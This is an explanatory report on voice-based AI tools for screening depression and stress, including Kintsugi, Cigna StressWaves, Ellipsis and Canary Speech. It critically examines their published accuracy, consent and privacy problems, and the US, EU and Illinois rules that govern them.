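Kintsugi, a Californian start-up, analyzed the sound of the voice and ignored the words. It drew on recordings from 250,000 people who kept voice journals, according to Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* (2023). For the main published test, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds on their own phone or computer. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained after the researchers removed ineligible or fraudulent entries and unusable audio. The researchers trained the tool on 10,442 of them and evaluated it on the other 4,456.

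The tool gave no result for 920 of the 4,456 people and recommended further evaluation. Among the remaining 3,536, its sensitivity was 0.71 and its specificity 0.74 against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Leaving out the least certain fifth makes both figures look better. If the 920 included the same share of positive scores as the rest, the tool flagged only about 57% of all the people with positive scores. A clinician is supposed to screen the people without a result, so they are not necessarily missed, but that screening is some of the work the tool was meant to save.

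About 46% of the people who got a verdict had positive scores. Among 1,000 people from the American telephone survey, the tool would flag about 300, roughly 240 of them wrongly. The study does not describe a third group reserved for a final test, so the 4,456 may also have been used to set the thresholds.

Even so, this is better evidence that the voice itself carries signs of depression than anything from the DAIC interviews, where systems using only sound found almost none. The training group was nearly a hundred times larger than DAIC-WOZ's. A breakdown by sex also rules out the possibility that the system was just using the speaker's sex to predict depression.

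| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Men | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Under 60 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 60 and over | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

If the tool had only recognized women's voices and flagged them more often, J would be close to 0 within each sex. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the tool finds fewer depressed men because only 27% of the training group were men. But it separates people with high and low scores equally well in both sexes, which suggests a simpler cause, that men's scores run lower and the tool uses the same threshold for everyone. A separate threshold for men might close most of the gap. Some of the accuracy could still come from other cues, such as where people were when they recorded. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it.

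### Kintsugi and the FDA

Kintsugi wanted clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the De Novo route, which is for lower-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the company's founder, Chang, lists four one-hour meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025. They covered the reference standard, the minimum accuracy and the design of later studies. The company also registered a study of up to 1,000 adults that would compare the tool with clinicians' structured diagnostic interviews, according to DecenTrialz, a trial directory.

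Chang says the tool was validated in that study but gives no measured sensitivity or specificity. The slides defend a tool that gives no result for 35% of people on the grounds that fewer than 4% of American primary care visits include any screening. That argument doesn't address how many of the results would be right.

The FDA never ruled on the tool. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that Kintsugi closed in early 2026 without filing its request, after spending $16 million on regulatory work. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reports that the money ran out before the final submission and that federal government shutdowns had slowed the process. The closure is therefore evidence of the cost of seeking FDA authorization, but it tells us little about the tool itself.

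Kintsugi's founder, Chang, announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company would release its core work for anyone to use. AlphaNeural, a third-party site, carries what appears to be the released model. According to its description, the *Annals of Family Medicine* study tested a predecessor, so the published accuracy figures may not apply. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the records of training and safety testing that regulators expect. A company that built on the model would probably have to validate it again.

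### The Cigna StressWaves Test

The health insurer Cigna (2021) launched StressWaves, a 90-second test that scores stress from pitch, tone, word choice and pauses. Cigna built it with Ellipsis Health, which also makes depression models. StressWaves does not measure depression, but it is one of the few released speech tools that outsiders have tested.

Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, had 60 adults take the test twice within ten minutes, in a quiet room with the same headset. The intraclass correlation between the two scores was −0.106, and even a value of 0 would mean that the first score could not be used to predict the second. The group's average barely changed (13.5, then 12.8), so the scores looked plausible overall while individual results changed almost at random.

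The scores also correlated at only 0.20 with an established stress questionnaire, which was not statistically significant. A sample of 60 can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.33 or more, so a weak link remains possible. All but one participant answered a different question the second time, which probably added some variation to the scores. But Cigna let users choose among eight questions and encouraged them to retake the test, so switching questions was part of normal use. Cigna advertised "clinical-grade" performance. Neither the Kintsugi study nor the published test of Ellipsis's depression model could check repeatability, because each person contributed only one recording.

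### Other voice products in late 2026

In that Ellipsis test, Karlin and colleagues ran the model on 2,007 ordinary telephone calls between members of a health insurer and case managers, who had asked the PHQ-9 questions aloud. Annotators removed the questionnaire before the model processed the rest. On 671 calls whose scores the company had not seen, the AUC was 0.81 and the mean absolute error was 4.06 points. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.72.

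These calls are much closer to real use than interviews with Ellie, but the test has some of the same weaknesses. The text part of the model received the case manager's lines, which could reveal the answer, as Ellie's prompts do. Errors in separating the speakers also affected the removal of the questionnaire, so some of the answers may have remained. The paper reports that accuracy was similar across age, sex, type of call and social disadvantage, but it gives an AUC of 0.81 for all 11 subgroups, the smallest with 51 people, while the concordance correlation ranges from 0.44 to 0.61. Identical AUCs are very unlikely, and they may be the overall figure repeated.

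Ellipsis Health now sells Sage, an automated care manager that speaks with patients. The company raised $45 million for Sage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*. In April 2026 it announced that it would add another company's triage tools.

Canary Speech has gone furthest in putting voice analysis into software that clinicians already use. Its product Canary Ambient looks for signs of depression, anxiety and Alzheimer's disease during a conversation and can analyze one speaker or both, according to Speech Technology's *Canary Speech Launches Canary Ambient*. In June 2026, the company made it available for telehealth visits on Zoom (Canary Speech, 2026). It has also connected its analysis to Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which listens to appointments and helps doctors with their notes. An add-on could therefore let note-taking software screen patients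 for depression without their noticing any difference.

There is much less evidence of accuracy. In a fact sheet that Microsoft hosts, Canary Speech reports a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.54 for its anxiety model. At that specificity, the model flags 46% of people who don't have the condition. A self-report questionnaire did about as well in the same comparison, which is a reason to doubt both the questionnaire and the model.

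Other firms sell to patients or consumers. By 2024, Sonde Health had put its voice score into life-insurance health apps, wearables and cars, according to *New Study Shows Promise for Voice-Based Mental Health Monitoring* (Pennic, 2024). The company's validation study followed 104 psychiatric outpatients. The French company Callyope analyzes phone calls between patients and caregivers they choose, according to Google for Startups. Limbic, which makes mental health software, decided against speech analysis, partly because people might not want their sensitive thoughts recorded (Axios, 2023).

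### Documented uses outside the clinic

Some analysis already goes beyond what people agreed to. The insurer's members in the Ellipsis study had consented to recording "for quality and training purposes", and the company later used those recordings to test a depression model. The researchers had internal approval, removed identifying details and did not use the scores in anyone's care. Chang presented it as an advantage that Kintsugi's analysis was "invisible to the patient". Callyope's patients choose to be monitored, but their calls also include a caregiver.

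Insurers and employers are customers too. Cigna offered its stress test to the public, and Sonde's score is in life insurers' apps, though neither case shows an insurer using a score to set a price or refuse cover. In *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch*, Canary's chief executive, O'Connell (2026), writes that voice assessments are moving into employee wellness platforms and HR dashboards, and expects more than 100 large organizations to deploy them by early 2027. This forecast comes from a company that sells the technology. O'Connell also describes hospitals using voice analysis to estimate the risk of violence in a room before a nurse enters. The system supposedly rates the room and not the individual, but the two are hard to tell apart when the room has only one patient.

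Police forces and schools provide older examples of related technology, though neither example involves a depression score from an interview. American police have long used "voice stress" software as a lie detector. In a jail study that Damphousse described in the *NIJ Journal* in 2008, two such programs detected only about 15% of the arrestees who lied about recent drug use. Many American schools use software that scans students' writing for signs of self-harm. In 2025, the Associated Press and The Seattle Times reported that a district in Vancouver, Washington, had released almost 3,500 sensitive student documents without redacting them.

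### Feared uses

None of these sources documents an employer rejecting an applicant, or an insurer raising a premium, because of a speech-based depression score. Such decisions might go unreported, since the applicant would never learn of the score. Hart raises the concern that Kintsugi's open release makes this use of scores easier. Chang replied that the organizations with the most reason to abuse the model also face the highest barriers to using it, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. Those barriers are now mostly legal, because anyone with some technical skill can run the model.

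In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring a medical examination before a job offer, and a test meant to reveal depression would probably count as one. Voluntary health programs are allowed, but the employer should generally receive only group results, so an HR dashboard showing individual scores would be hard to defend. Federal law also bars health insurers from charging people more because of depression, but that protection doesn't cover life or disability insurance.

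Removing names from recordings offers little protection, because a voice identifies its owner. Yeh and colleagues' models recognized up to 95% of speakers in DAIC-WOZ. Under the standard method in US health privacy rules, an organization must remove voiceprints, among other identifiers, before it can treat data as anonymous. The rules apply to health care providers and insurers, but usually not to makers of wellness apps that people download. A leaked database of labeled recordings could link an identifiable voice to a psychiatric score for life.

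### US medical-device law

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also excluded some tools that advise clinicians, provided they let the clinician review the basis for the advice and don't analyze certain medical signals. A tool that uses a neural network to compute a score from someone's voice would have trouble meeting those conditions.

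A wellness label keeps an app outside device review only if the maker's claims support it. An app that offers to help with stress can stay outside, while one that claims to detect signs of moderate to severe depression should not. This boundary was a main subject of the November 2025 meeting recorded in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that companies market one way and people use another, and expected AI note-taking tools to move towards diagnosis. Slingshot AI argued that its chatbot Ash was a low-risk wellness product that could not diagnose, although its researchers have trained a model to estimate users' PHQ-9 scores.

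The committee considered generative AI devices, not voice classifiers like Kintsugi's, but its advice is relevant to both. Members saw much greater risk in a device that diagnoses depression without a clinician. Such a device would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, which they said current systems can't do reliably. They wanted evidence beyond PHQ-9 scores, including the rate of missed safety events.

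The advice does not bind the FDA. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from an app company, Moen (2026) found no public follow-up by September 29, 2026. None of the 1,614 devices on the agency's AI list was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The UK medicines regulator has published guidance on when voice-enabled products count as medical devices, according to GMJ News' *UK Regulator Clarifies Classification Rules for Voice-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

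The United States has not settled who is responsible for a wrong result. At the FDA meeting, one committee member asked whether it would be developers, clinicians or patients. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot, thought developers should be responsible when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that in practice the organization deploying the tool is usually liable. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorization to defend themselves against claims by injured patients.

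### The EU AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inference from biometric data, which includes the voice. A system that processed only a written transcript would probably fall outside the ban, even though systems such as SIGMA get most of their accuracy from the words.

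The European Commission listed systems that detect burnout or depression at work or school as an example of a prohibited use in its February 2025 guidelines, which are not binding on courts. It rejected the argument that depression falls outside the ban because it is a disorder and not an emotion. It also limited the medical exception to therapeutic uses of approved medical devices. A product sold as "wellness" can therefore avoid regulation in the United States but does not qualify for the exception in a European workplace. An employer may not analyze call-center agents' emotions from their voices. The ban does not cover customers, but since August 2, 2026 companies have had to tell them about the analysis.

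Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk. So are medical devices that need outside assessment, which generally include software that informs a diagnosis. Developers must manage risks, document their data, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The original deadlines were August 2, 2026 for emotion recognition and August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. If that amendment did not take effect, the original deadlines apply and the first has already passed.

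Under the Act, the developer must meet these requirements and the organization using the system must supervise it. Fines for a banned use can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An injured person would rely on other law, such as the EU's new product liability rules. These treat software as a product, cover medically recognized psychological harm and apply to products sold after December 9, 2026.

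### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they need the client's written consent if the software uses a recording of the session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist would, or "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist in Illinois who ran Canary Ambient or Kintsugi's model during a session would probably break the law, even if a human made every decision.

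The prohibition doesn't cover physicians, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves them out, so a family doctor could still use such a tool. Self-help products that don't claim to provide therapy are also exempt, so a wellness label can keep a product outside this Act. An insurer or employer that analyzes calls without offering therapy is probably outside it too. Where the Act applies, it assigns responsibility more clearly than federal law does. The therapist is responsible for everything the software produces, and the state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.
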